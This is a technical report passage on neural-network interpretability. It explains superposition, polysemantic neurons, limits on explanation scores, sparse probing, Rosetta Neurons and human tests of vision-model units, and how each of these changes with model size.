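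Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself. For a feature in the pentagon, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², or about 2.5, so its capacity is 0.4. The five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, which is the highest total possible.

To minimise the loss, a network should give extra capacity to the feature where it would reduce the loss most. At the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would keep reducing the loss by more than this amount until the feature has the dimension to itself. It gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

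Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a small network that computes a weighted sum of squared feature values. The result depends on the feature's weight v, its kurtosis k and a threshold λ that makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, extreme values. For k above 3,

- a feature gets its own dimension if v is at least λ
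- it shares dimensions if v is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ
- the network ignores it if v is lower still.

Suppose each feature is usually 0 and otherwise takes a value of fixed size, positive or negative with equal probability. If each feature is active on one input in 21, then k = 21, and features with weights between 0.1λ and λ share dimensions. If each is active on one input in 201, the range widens to between 0.01λ and λ, so rarer features produce more sharing. If k is 3 or less, sharing never helps, and the network represents the most important features separately and ignores the rest.

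### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

A network can also have polysemantic neurons when it has at least one neuron per feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on how this happens. Because the network starts with random weights, two features may by chance be drawn to the same neuron. Noise in training, or a penalty that favours few active neurons, can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism mathematically in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

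A rough calculation shows that features could often share a neuron by chance. If each feature were assigned to a neuron at random, and there were as many neurons as features, about 63 per cent of features would share a neuron with at least one other. With ten times as many neurons, about 10 per cent would. Real training is less random than this because it tends to separate features that interfere badly.

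The 2024 review mentions dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random, as another possible cause of polysemanticity. Storing a feature in several neurons can protect it from dropout, and each of those neurons may then hold several features.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* argues that demonstrating superposition would require researchers to recover more features from a layer than it has dimensions.

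### The highest score for one of several meanings

The following calculation is original to this report and gives the highest score a description can get if it names only one of a neuron's meanings.

Suppose that a neuron fires with a strength of 1 on a fraction p of all tokens and is inactive on the rest. It has m unrelated meanings, each responsible for an equal share of these tokens. The description names one meaning, and the simulator applies it perfectly, predicting 1 for the fraction p/m of tokens that fit and 0 for all others. The quantities in the correlation are then

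- covariance: p/m − p × p/m = (p/m)(1 − p)
- variance of the real activations: p(1 − p)
- variance of the simulated activations: (p/m)(1 − p/m).

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

r = √((1 − p) / (m − p))

A simulator given only the description cannot score higher. It can only predict one value for tokens that fit the description and another for the rest, and any two values give the same correlation as long as the first is higher.

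For a neuron with two meanings that fires on 20 per cent of tokens (p = 0.2), the limit is √(0.8/1.8), or 0.67. For a neuron with m meanings that rarely fires, p is close to 0 and the limit is about 1/√m.

| Number of meanings | Limit if the neuron fires on 20% of tokens | Limit if it fires very rarely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
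| 10 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

If a description covers c of the m meanings of a rarely firing neuron, the limit becomes √(c/m). Covering three of five meanings instead of one would raise it from 0.45 to 0.77. This is one reason a longer description, or a separate one for each meaning, can help.

For this effect alone to explain GPT-2 XL's average score of 0.15, a typical neuron would need about 44 equal meanings. With NeuronScope's averages of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron, scores could reach about 0.67 to 0.43. NeuronScope examined only strong activations and may have missed many meanings, but errors by the explainer and simulator probably also lowered the 2023 scores considerably.

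Meanings don't usually have equal strength, however. For a neuron that fires rarely, the limit is more generally

r = √(squared activation from the named meaning / total squared activation)

where both quantities are sums over all tokens. Consider a neuron with a primary meaning that produces activations of 10 and four secondary meanings that produce activations of 3, all equally common. A description of the primary meaning could score √(100/136), or 0.86. If the same five meanings were equally strong, it could score only 0.45. The score therefore depends less on the number of meanings than on how evenly the neuron's activity is divided between them.

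The choice of test excerpts can have the same effect. For example, German words dominate the top excerpts of the Pythia neuron N111. If those words accounted for 80 per cent of the squared activation in a test sample, a description that mentioned only them could score √0.8, or 0.89. If they accounted for only 5 per cent in random text, the same description could score at most 0.22.

More superposition should lower random-only scores in most cases, but it may not lower top-and-random scores much if one meaning dominates the strongest activations. If both scores fall, the meanings may be about equally strong, or something other than superposition may be responsible. The score is calculated the same way whether a neuron has several meanings because of superposition or by chance, so it cannot be used to tell which is the cause.

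### More neurons and more features

A larger model has more neurons, which should reduce superposition if the number of features stays the same. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that toy models with more neurons had more monosemantic neurons. The fraction of neurons that were monosemantic peaked when there was one neuron per feature. On this view, enlarging a model that has fewer neurons than features should make the average neuron easier to explain.

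But a larger model can also represent features that a smaller one ignores. In Elhage and colleagues' experiment with 400 equally important and equally rare features, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. The number of features per dimension stayed the same, so size alone would not change the scores.

Capacity theory can lead to the same conclusion when features differ in importance. Suppose all features are equally rare and importance falls as a power of rank, so each doubling of rank divides importance by the same factor. A larger network has a lower threshold λ, so more features get their own dimensions and more share dimensions, but both numbers grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. This continues until the network represents every feature, after which further growth reduces sharing.

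The features a larger language model adds are probably rarer than those a smaller one has. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, who probably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. More features can share a neuron when they are rarer, so the number of features per neuron could rise with model size. If so, the theory predicts that scores fall as models grow.

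The rarity of features may also explain why a larger fraction of neurons are polysemantic in later layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues suggest that these layers represent higher-level features, which are rarer. A dog's floppy ear, for example, appears in fewer places than a simple edge.

Theory doesn't settle the direction of the effect, because the direction depends on how quickly the number of features grows with model size. For instance, in their model of neuron populations, Dravid and colleagues assume that features outnumber neurons at every size and that the number of cleanly isolated features grows more slowly than the number of neurons.

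### Overlap in real language models

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes a partial phase from full representation in a toy network. In the partial phase, the network represents more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out, so a wider network can use its extra dimensions for the missing features. Once the network represents every feature, extra width can only reduce the overlap between features.

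In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a version of the toy model in which some features were more common than others. They controlled superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights. They then measured overlap in real language models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

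With little superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and its error depended on how often the missing ones appeared. With strong superposition, it represented all the features, and its error was roughly proportional to 1/d, where d is its width (number of dimensions). This held for several patterns of feature frequency. Networks with more superposition also had lower error at the same width.

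The 1/d pattern has a geometric explanation. If a network represents ν features as vectors of length 1 and spreads them out as evenly as possible, their average squared overlap is

(ν − d) / (d(ν − 1))

When there are many more features than dimensions, the lowest possible average squared overlap between features is close to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, has an average squared overlap of 0.375. In 1,000 dimensions, the average can be as low as about 0.001, even for a very large number of features.

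For the real models, Liu, Liu and Gore treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They examined the language model head, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. It has one vector per token, typically more than 50,000 in at most a few thousand dimensions. None of these vectors had a length of zero, so the researchers concluded that the models represented all tokens and were in strong superposition. The average squared overlap between the vectors fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, though the data were noisy and the researchers did not fit a line to them.

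They also fitted a formula to the models' prediction errors on four text collections:

L = C/d^α + L₀

Here C/d^α is the part of the error that depends on width, and L₀ is a constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted value of α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's value of 1. With α at 0.91, doubling the width would remove about 47 per cent of the width-dependent error. Other causes could also explain the fit, since wider models in these families also have more layers. The researchers acknowledge that processing in the layers contributes to the error as well.

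Tokens have to share dimensions less in the language model head as the model gets wider, because the number of tokens is fixed in advance. With 50,000 tokens, Pythia 70M has about 98 tokens for each of its 512 dimensions, and Pythia 6.9B has about 12 for each of its 4,096. The number of features in an MLP layer is unknown and may grow with the model, so the falling overlap doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that superposition makes larger models harder to explain. The vectors in the language model head also have no neurons of their own, so the measurements don't show how many meanings an MLP neuron has.

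Even finding the same 1/d pattern in an MLP layer would not settle the question, because the average overlap between two features can fall while the total overlap stays the same. By the formula above, 10,000 features in 100 dimensions have an average squared overlap of about 0.01, and 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions have about 0.001. But each feature overlaps with ten times as many others in the second case, so its squared overlaps add up to 99 in both. A neuron's score depends on how much of its total activity comes from meanings its description leaves out, and the average overlap between pairs of features does not measure that.

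## How neuron selectivity changes with size in language models

Researchers have also studied neurons directly in models of different sizes. Some chose a known feature, such as "text in French", and looked for neurons that respond to it. Others sampled neurons at random or looked for neurons that behave alike in separately trained models. Most of these measurements don't need a written description of the neuron, so weak explainers and simulators can't distort them.

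### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether the input has some property. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer. Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes, which can use only k of them. Such a probe predicts that the feature is present when

b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … > 0

where the m are the neurons' activations, b and the w are learned numbers, and at most k of the w differ from zero. If a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron tracks the feature. If the probe only works with a larger k, the information lies in several neurons.

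Trying every set of k neurons takes too long, since even the smallest Pythia model has about 2 million pairs of neurons in each layer. The simplest shortcut is to rank neurons by how much their average activation differs between inputs with the feature and inputs without it. To compare model sizes, the team first used this ranking to select the best candidates in each layer. They then trained a series of probes on fewer and fewer neurons, from 256 down to 1, each time keeping those with the largest weights.

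"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using probes for over 100 features in ten collections. The collections include parts of speech, programming languages, compound words and the occupations of people named in the text. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, the probes used each neuron's average activation over the passage.

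The researchers scored each probe on new text by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a probe detects every French passage but half of its French predictions are wrong, it has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

One neuron chosen with the simple ranking reached 0.83 on average across models and features, using the best layer for each feature, and eight neurons reached 0.89. One random neuron reached 0.57. Many of the chosen features therefore had a neuron that tracked them fairly well.

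A neuron can have a high F1 score without being monosemantic. One neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of scientific paper titles, but those titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score. GPT-4's descriptions of neurons can score too high for the same reason.

### Compound words and whole contexts

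The probes covered 21 compound words, using short passages that ended either in the whole compound or in a pair of words containing only one half of it. The single neurons that separated the two kinds of passage almost perfectly were polysemantic, like the Pythia neuron N111.

In Pythia 1B, three neurons in the same layer fire on "social security". Each also fires on other things, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations observed. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 3 on "social security" and up to 5 on its other triggers, and no two neurons share another trigger. The sum is then 9 for "social security" and at most 5 for anything else.

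Compound words suit superposition because only one of them can end at any given token, so their features are never active at the same time. In the toy models, superposition worked badly when several features were active at once.

The team also found large input weights combined with strongly negative biases in about the first quarter of the layers. An idealised calculation shows that superposition would produce this pattern, so they infer that superposition is much more common in early layers than in later ones. They say other factors could also explain the weights. If they are right about superposition, it does not explain why scores fell with depth in GPT-2 XL, where most of the best-explained neurons were in the first few layers.

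Features of a whole passage seemed to have dedicated neurons, mostly in the middle layers. In Pythia 1B, neuron 3108 in layer 6 fires on the word "return" in Go code, but not in other programming languages that use the word. The team suggests that such features are important enough to justify a whole neuron. They are also harder to represent in superposition because, unlike compound words, several can be present at once.

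Removing one French neuron raised prediction error by 8 per cent in the smallest model and by 0.2 per cent in the largest. The largest model had 43 times as many neurons as the smallest, and the effect was 40 times smaller. This is consistent with a single neuron's importance being inversely proportional to the number of neurons, but two measurements are too few to establish that.

### Rarer features and neuron splitting

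Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but the pattern depended on the kind of feature. Probes that used only a few neurons improved with model size for programming languages and facts about people, but changed little for parts of speech and compound words. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models had the sparsest representations.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two processes that have opposite effects. In the first, larger models learn rarer features. According to the quantization hypothesis, models learn features in order of how much each reduces the prediction error, and a larger model learns more of them. Even a small model learns parts of speech, so increasing model size changes little for those features. Some facts about people have a dedicated neuron only in larger models.

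The other process is neuron splitting, in which a larger model has several specific neurons where a smaller one has a single general neuron. For example, a small model's neuron for words in capital letters might be replaced in a larger model by separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet.

A feature that is split across several neurons appears less sparse when measured with a probe. If three neurons each cover a different third of the words in capitals, the best single neuron has a precision of 1 but a recall of one third, so its F1 falls from 1 to 0.5. A probe that uses all three neurons (k = 3) would still score 1.

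If neurons become more specific as models grow, their explanation scores could fall without any neuron becoming polysemantic. Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron that responds only to abbreviations as "words in capital letters", and this description predicts activity on three times as many tokens as it should. If words in capitals are rare, the explanation's score can be at most about √(1/3), or 0.58, even with a perfect simulator. Bills and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations were often too broad, which would lower scores more in a model with more specific neurons.

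Part of the average gain from size may come from having more neurons to search. A layer of Pythia 6.9B has eight times as many neurons as a layer of Pythia 70M, so its best neuron would fit a feature somewhat better by chance alone. Gurnee and colleagues compared their probes with random mixtures of neurons, but they didn't pick the best mixture out of thousands, so the comparison doesn't correct for this.

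A probe also can't always distinguish superposition from a combination of simpler features. A model could detect living female footballers using one neuron for people who are alive, one for women and one for football. A probe for this feature would need three neurons (k = 3) even if each were monosemantic.

### Neurons that detect single tokens

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied much larger models and did not choose features in advance. They used Meta's OPT family, which ranges from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses the ReLU activation function, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly 0, and the researchers only had to record whether each neuron was active.

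They defined a token detector as a neuron that meets two conditions for a group of at most five tokens:

- it fires at least 95 per cent of the time when one of these tokens appears
- these tokens account for at least 95 per cent of its activations.

A token detector usually responds to variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather" with and without a leading space. Larger models had more token detectors, but the 5,351 in the 66-billion-parameter model were still well under 1 per cent of its neurons. The detectors in each layer mostly covered tokens that earlier layers did not, and together the detectors covered more than 10,000 tokens.

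Larger models had more "dead" neurons, which did not fire once in more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of neurons were dead. These neurons may be useless, or may respond to something so rare that the text did not include it.

Both trends concern the first half of the layers, since Voita and colleagues found almost no dead neurons in the second half. Their explanation is that early layers represent a limited number of simple patterns, such as words, so a larger model can dedicate a neuron to more of them. Later layers represent finer shades of meaning, which outnumber the neurons at any model size.

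This seems to contradict the finding that early layers in Pythia rely heavily on superposition. However, a layer could have separate neurons for some tokens and still use shared neurons for compound words, because there are far more word combinations than tokens. The largest OPT model also has nearly ten times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the probing study.

Token detectors are easy to describe briefly, so having more of them should raise the scores of early layers. If scores fall in a large model with more token detectors, most of the decline would have to come from other neurons. Dead neurons would not lower the average directly, because the score is a correlation, which is undefined when a neuron's activation never changes.

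### Neurons chosen at random

Probes and token detectors pick out a layer's most selective neurons, whereas an average explanation score depends mainly on ordinary ones. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposed that larger models have a smaller proportion of monosemantic neurons and that this decrease helps them perform better.

*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) tests the proposed decrease on 1,000 random neurons from each size of model, using three of the feature collections from the sparse probing study. The researchers gave each neuron a monosemanticity score on every input. They then compared the scores on inputs with the neuron's best-matching feature with those on all inputs, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

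D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the fractions of scores in each set that are at most x. D is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if their ranges don't overlap. If 80 per cent of the feature's inputs but only 10 per cent of all inputs score above some value, D is at least 0.7.

D fell as models grew, so the typical neuron's best feature stood out less. This is consistent with more superposition in larger models, but feature splitting, where neurons respond to narrower features, could have the same effect. Models of every size were tested on the same features, and a neuron that fired only on French legal terms would distinguish French text as a whole less clearly than a general French neuron would.

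*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) found no consistent relationship between monosemanticity and capability across models. It also found that further training on human preferences consistently made a given model more monosemantic, so monosemanticity depends on more than the number of parameters.

### Matching neurons across models

Another way to find selective neurons is to look for ones that recur in two models trained separately on similar text. Both models should benefit from a neuron for an important feature. If a neuron mixes many features, the mixture probably depends on chance events in training, so the other model is unlikely to have a matching neuron.

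Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. Between 1 and 5 per cent of neurons fired on the same inputs across the models, and most of these had a clear interpretation. The study did not show how that percentage changes with model size.

Dravid and colleagues measured how neuron selectivity changes with size in models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, which also differ in design and training data. They use the term "Rosetta Neuron" for a neuron whose activation pattern recurs in an independently trained model. To find these neurons, they ran two models of about the same size on the same roughly 10 million tokens of text.

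Different models often split the same text into different tokens, so the researchers cut the text only where both models had a token boundary and averaged each neuron's activations within each piece. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. The explanation score uses the same measure, but here both sets of activations were real.

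Two neurons in different models match if each is the other's nearest neighbour, meaning the neuron in the other model that has the highest correlation with it. In this invented example, each model has three neurons.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A1 and B1 match, and so do A3 and B3. The nearest neighbour of A2 is B1, but B1 is closer to A1, so A2 has no match. B2 has no match either, because its nearest neighbour is A3, which matches B3.

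The rule compares correlations only with each other and does not require a match to be strong, so it could produce matches by chance. Dravid and colleagues repeated the procedure on untrained networks and found few matches and no trend with size. When they shuffled the text positions for one of two trained models, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. The trend therefore reflects what the models learned from text.

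### A power law below 1

The researchers fitted the number of Rosetta Neurons, R, to a power law in the average number of neurons in the two models, x:

R = c·x^α

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this relationship is a straight line with slope α. Across model families, α ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7 for models with up to about 30 billion parameters. Since α is below 1, larger models have more shared neurons, but these make up a smaller fraction of the total. The table shows the effect of having ten times as many neurons.

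| Exponent α | Number of shared neurons | Shared neurons' fraction of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% of its former value |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times as many | 40% of its former value |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times as many | 50% of its former value |

The models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of shared neurons would grow about tenfold over this range, and their fraction of all neurons would fall to about a fifth of its value in the smallest model.

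Each line accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation but is fitted to only three to six points. The similarity of the exponents across different pairs of families is more convincing. The exponent also changed little when the researchers accepted looser matches, and the same trend appeared when a neuron had to recur in three families.

### Why the number of shared neurons grows slowly

Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a theory that, like the capacity theory of Scherlis and colleagues, treats training as the division of a limited resource among features. They rank features by importance, with r = 1 for the most important, and assume that importance falls as a power of rank:

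wᵣ = C·r^(−β), with β greater than 1

If β is 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first. The theory also assumes that features outnumber neurons at every size.

The isolation of a feature, sᵣ, describes the neuron that represents it most cleanly:

sᵣ = variance due to feature r / (variance due to other features + noise)

If s is 3, the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance. The theory then supposes that training finds the values of s that maximise

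Σ wᵣ·log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm comes from treating the neuron as a noisy reading of the feature. The uncertainty that remains about the feature is 1/(1 + s), so raising s from 0 to 1 halves it, while raising s from 9 to 10 only lowers it from 0.10 to 0.09. The limit is proportional to N because the total variance of the activations grows with the number of neurons.

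At the best allocation, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that has any. In symbols,

wᵣ / (1 + sᵣ) = λ

for some constant λ, which gives sᵣ = wᵣ/λ − 1. Isolation therefore falls with rank until it reaches 0 at some rank r₀, where wᵣ equals λ. Writing λ in terms of r₀ gives

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and 0 beyond it

The total isolation has to equal κN. Replacing the sum with an integral from 1 to r₀ gives

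κN = [r₀^β − β·r₀] / (β − 1) + 1

Since β is greater than 1, the term r₀^β dominates when r₀ is large. N is then proportional to r₀^β, so r₀ is proportional to N^(1/β).

Suppose a feature needs an isolation of at least τ to produce a match. By the formula for sᵣ, features up to rank r₀·(1 + τ)^(−1/β) meet this threshold. That rank is a fixed fraction of r₀, so the number of Rosetta Neurons also grows in proportion to N^(1/β), with 1/β below 1.

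The table works this out for β = 2, κ = 1 and τ = 3.

| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Features clean enough to match | about 50 | about 500 |
| As a fraction of all neurons | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Isolation of feature 10 | 101 | 10,019 |
| Isolation of feature 80 | 0.6 | 156 |
| Isolation of feature 600 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Average isolation of the matching features | about 200 | about 2,000 |
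| Isolation left per remaining neuron | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

A network with a hundred times as many neurons has ten times as many features that are clean enough to match. These features are also about ten times cleaner on average, and they include feature 80, which was too mixed to match in the smaller network. The remaining neurons are each a tenth as isolated. Dravid and colleagues call this separation the Neuron Polarization Effect.

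The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between 2 and about 1.4. The researchers did not measure β separately, so the theory can accommodate any exponent below 1, and the fit is only weak evidence for the theory. In their simulation, the number of matches also grew as predicted, but they had built the predicted isolation values into the simulated neurons. The simulation therefore shows that the matching procedure works, but it does not show that real networks divide their capacity this way. The polarization effect is a better test, because the researchers could measure selectivity without using the power law.

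Isolation also limits the explanation score. If a description captures a feature perfectly and the simulator reproduces the feature's values, the correlation with the neuron is √(s/(1 + s)), where s is the isolation. The correlation is 0.87 for an isolation of 3 and 0.45 for an isolation of 0.25. The second value equals the earlier limit for a rarely firing neuron with five equal meanings. If the theory is right, scores for shared neurons could rise with model size while scores for the rest fall.

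### Selectivity measured on the output

To test for polarization in language models, Dravid and colleagues looked at which tokens a neuron promotes. They compared the neuron's output weights with the vector for each token in the language model head, using the cosine of the angle between them, which gives one number per token. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of these numbers:

excess kurtosis = average of ((c − c̄)/σ)⁴ − 3

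where c is the cosine for a token, c̄ is the average cosine and σ is the standard deviation. A bell curve has an excess kurtosis of 0. If a neuron promoted 1 per cent of tokens equally and had no effect on the others, its excess kurtosis would be about 95. With 0.1 per cent of tokens, it would be about 995.

In Pythia, the average for Rosetta Neurons rose with model size, while the average for the other neurons fell slightly and stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same general pattern.

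This measure depends on the tokens a neuron promotes, whereas an explanation score depends on the text that activates it. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) argues that high kurtosis is a sign of a monosemantic neuron and that neurons with low kurtosis may combine several monosemantic directions. But a neuron that fires only on French text might promote thousands of French words slightly, which would give it low kurtosis even though it is easy to describe. A few neurons with very high kurtosis can also raise the average, so the rise in the average does not show that the typical Rosetta Neuron became more selective.

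Rosetta Neurons appeared at many depths, with no consistent pattern across model sizes. In Pythia 6.9B, they were more concentrated in early layers. Their distribution therefore does not generally explain why scores fall in later layers.

### A shift towards code and mathematics

The theory predicts that the additional shared neurons in larger models will respond to less important features, which are often rarer. To test this, Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that activated each Rosetta Neuron most strongly and sorted them by type of text. They then divided each type's share of these passages by its share of all tokens. For example, code makes up 12 per cent of the tokens, so if 24 per cent of the top passages were code, the ratio would be 2.

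As Pythia models grew, the ratios for code and mathematics rose, while those for general prose and conversation fell. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so greater exposure to code cannot explain this change. Qwen2.5 showed a similar shift. Neurons without a match had stable preferences at every size.

After reading its top passages, a language model labelled one of the specialised neurons, neuron 11168 in layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B, as a JavaScript neuron. The researchers tested this label by using the neuron to pick out JavaScript functions from a different collection with six programming languages, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.98. An unmatched neuron in the same layer had also received a JavaScript label based on its top passages, but it scored only 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. It fired on web programming more generally, including PHP code.

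The two neurons had similar labels, but only one label was accurate on new text. If this is typical, matching could help identify accurate labels. However, the researchers chose the matched neuron because it was the most strongly active of the shared JavaScript candidates, so a typical Rosetta Neuron's label may be less accurate.

### The same pattern in vision models

Dravid and colleagues also studied vision models with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They matched models that generate images with models that analyse them, using 50,000 generated images in place of text. The exponents were again between about 0.5 and 0.7.

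Here they could measure selectivity by what activates a neuron. For each neuron, they showed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, the 20 images that activated it most, with the active regions marked, and asked it whether a single visual feature explained all of them. The fraction of neurons judged monosemantic increased with model size for Rosetta Neurons and decreased for the others.

The researchers tested the judge by having it predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its judgments are still based only on top-activating images, so they may miss meanings that appear at weaker activations.

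DINOv3, a family of vision models from 2025, did not follow the power law. Its training method constrains the statistics of the model's intermediate representations to stay close to what they were earlier in training, and the researchers suspect that this changes how neurons represent features. The training method therefore also seems to affect how shared neurons grow with size.

### The effect on the average score

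A model's average explanation score can fall even if its most selective neurons become more selective and more numerous. In the invented example below, the larger model has ten times as many neurons and four times as many shared ones, as an exponent of 0.6 implies.

| | Smaller model | Larger model, other neurons unchanged | Larger model, other neurons harder to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
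| Shared neurons | 5,000 (5%) | 20,000 (2%) | 20,000 (2%) |
| Average score, shared neurons | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average score, other neurons | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Average score, all neurons | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

In the middle column, the average falls slightly, and only because shared neurons make up a smaller part of the total. If shared neurons are as rare as the 1 to 5 per cent found in GPT-2, losing all of them would lower the average by at most 0.05. The average can fall steeply only if the other neurons become much harder to explain.

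There is less evidence on those neurons. GPT-5.4 judged fewer of them to be monosemantic in larger vision models, and the random neurons in *Learning Towards Emergence* became less selective. In the language models that Dravid and colleagues studied, the kurtosis of those neurons was close to zero even at the smallest sizes, so it could not fall much further. Nobody measured how well descriptions of those neurons score in these language models.

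## Interpretability of neurons in vision models of different sizes

A set of pictures can explain a neuron in an image model, so researchers can test directly how well people understand it, without using a language model to write or apply a description. If neurons get harder to understand as models grow, regardless of the explainer's quality, people should do worse with larger image models. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran such a test on nine models.

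### Choosing between two images

The researchers tested units, which are neurons or, in convolutional networks, channels. A channel responds to the same learned pattern at every position in an image, and its activation is its average response over all positions.

For each unit, the right of the screen shows a participant nine images that excite it, and the left shows nine that suppress it. Two new images appear in the middle, one exciting and one suppressing. The participant picks the one that better matches the images on the right, without having to say what the unit responds to. The unit's score is the fraction of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

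The exciting images came from the 200 photographs that activated the unit most, the top 0.016 per cent of the roughly 1.3 million labelled photographs in the ImageNet training set. A second version of the task replaced the 18 example photographs with synthetic images. The researchers generated these by starting from random noise and changing it step by step to activate the unit as strongly or as weakly as possible.

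The study covered at least 84 randomly chosen units in each model and 767 in total, with about 30 answers per unit. More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks. The experiment cost about $12,000.

### Size, data and architecture

The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The researchers thought that scale might improve interpretability, partly because a larger model could give more features their own units instead of storing them in superposition.

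With natural images, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. No model scored higher than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT-B, scored lower. WideResNet-50 has wider layers than ResNet-50 but did not score meaningfully higher.

To test the effect of dataset size, Zimmermann and colleagues compared models trained on about 1 million ImageNet photographs with versions of the same architectures trained on 400 million images from the web. The larger dataset did not make neurons easier to interpret. But the training task also differed, because the web-trained models, called CLIP models, learned to match images with captions instead of sorting them into classes.

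Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every model tested with both. With synthetic images, scores also seemed to fall as the models' classification accuracy rose, but with photographs there was no such trend.

The researchers included enough units to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two models, which they considered the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They could therefore have missed a fall of a few points between the smallest and largest models.

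In seven of the nine models, a layer's position made little difference to how easy its units were to understand. In the two CLIP models, units in later layers were easier to understand, with rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.64 between a layer's position and its average score. None of the nine models showed a significant decline in scores with depth like the one in GPT-2 XL.

### Less extreme test images

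The scores of 80 per cent depend on using extreme test images. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, the researchers repeated the task with test images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of a unit's activations, but kept the same example images. Scores dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile. The units that people understood best in the original, easier task were not always the best understood in the harder versions.

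The harder test might be unfair if weaker activations formed a separate group with a different meaning. The researchers found no such group in the units they checked, whose activations tapered off smoothly. Those units could still have several meanings, because the activation ranges for different meanings can overlap.

These harder tests included only two models, both based on ResNet-50, so they don't show whether interpretability drops more in larger models when the images are less extreme.

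### Right answers without understanding the unit

The original test also lets people beat chance without knowing what excites a unit, and this flaw affects some models more than others. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the nine exciting images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what excites it. People should then have been right half the time, but they did better for both models tested because they could still use the suppressing images to eliminate an answer. If those images all show corn, for example, the test image with corn is probably the wrong choice, whatever the unit responds to.

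| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 83% | 80% |
| Uninformative exciting images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points gained from informative images | 23 | 27 |

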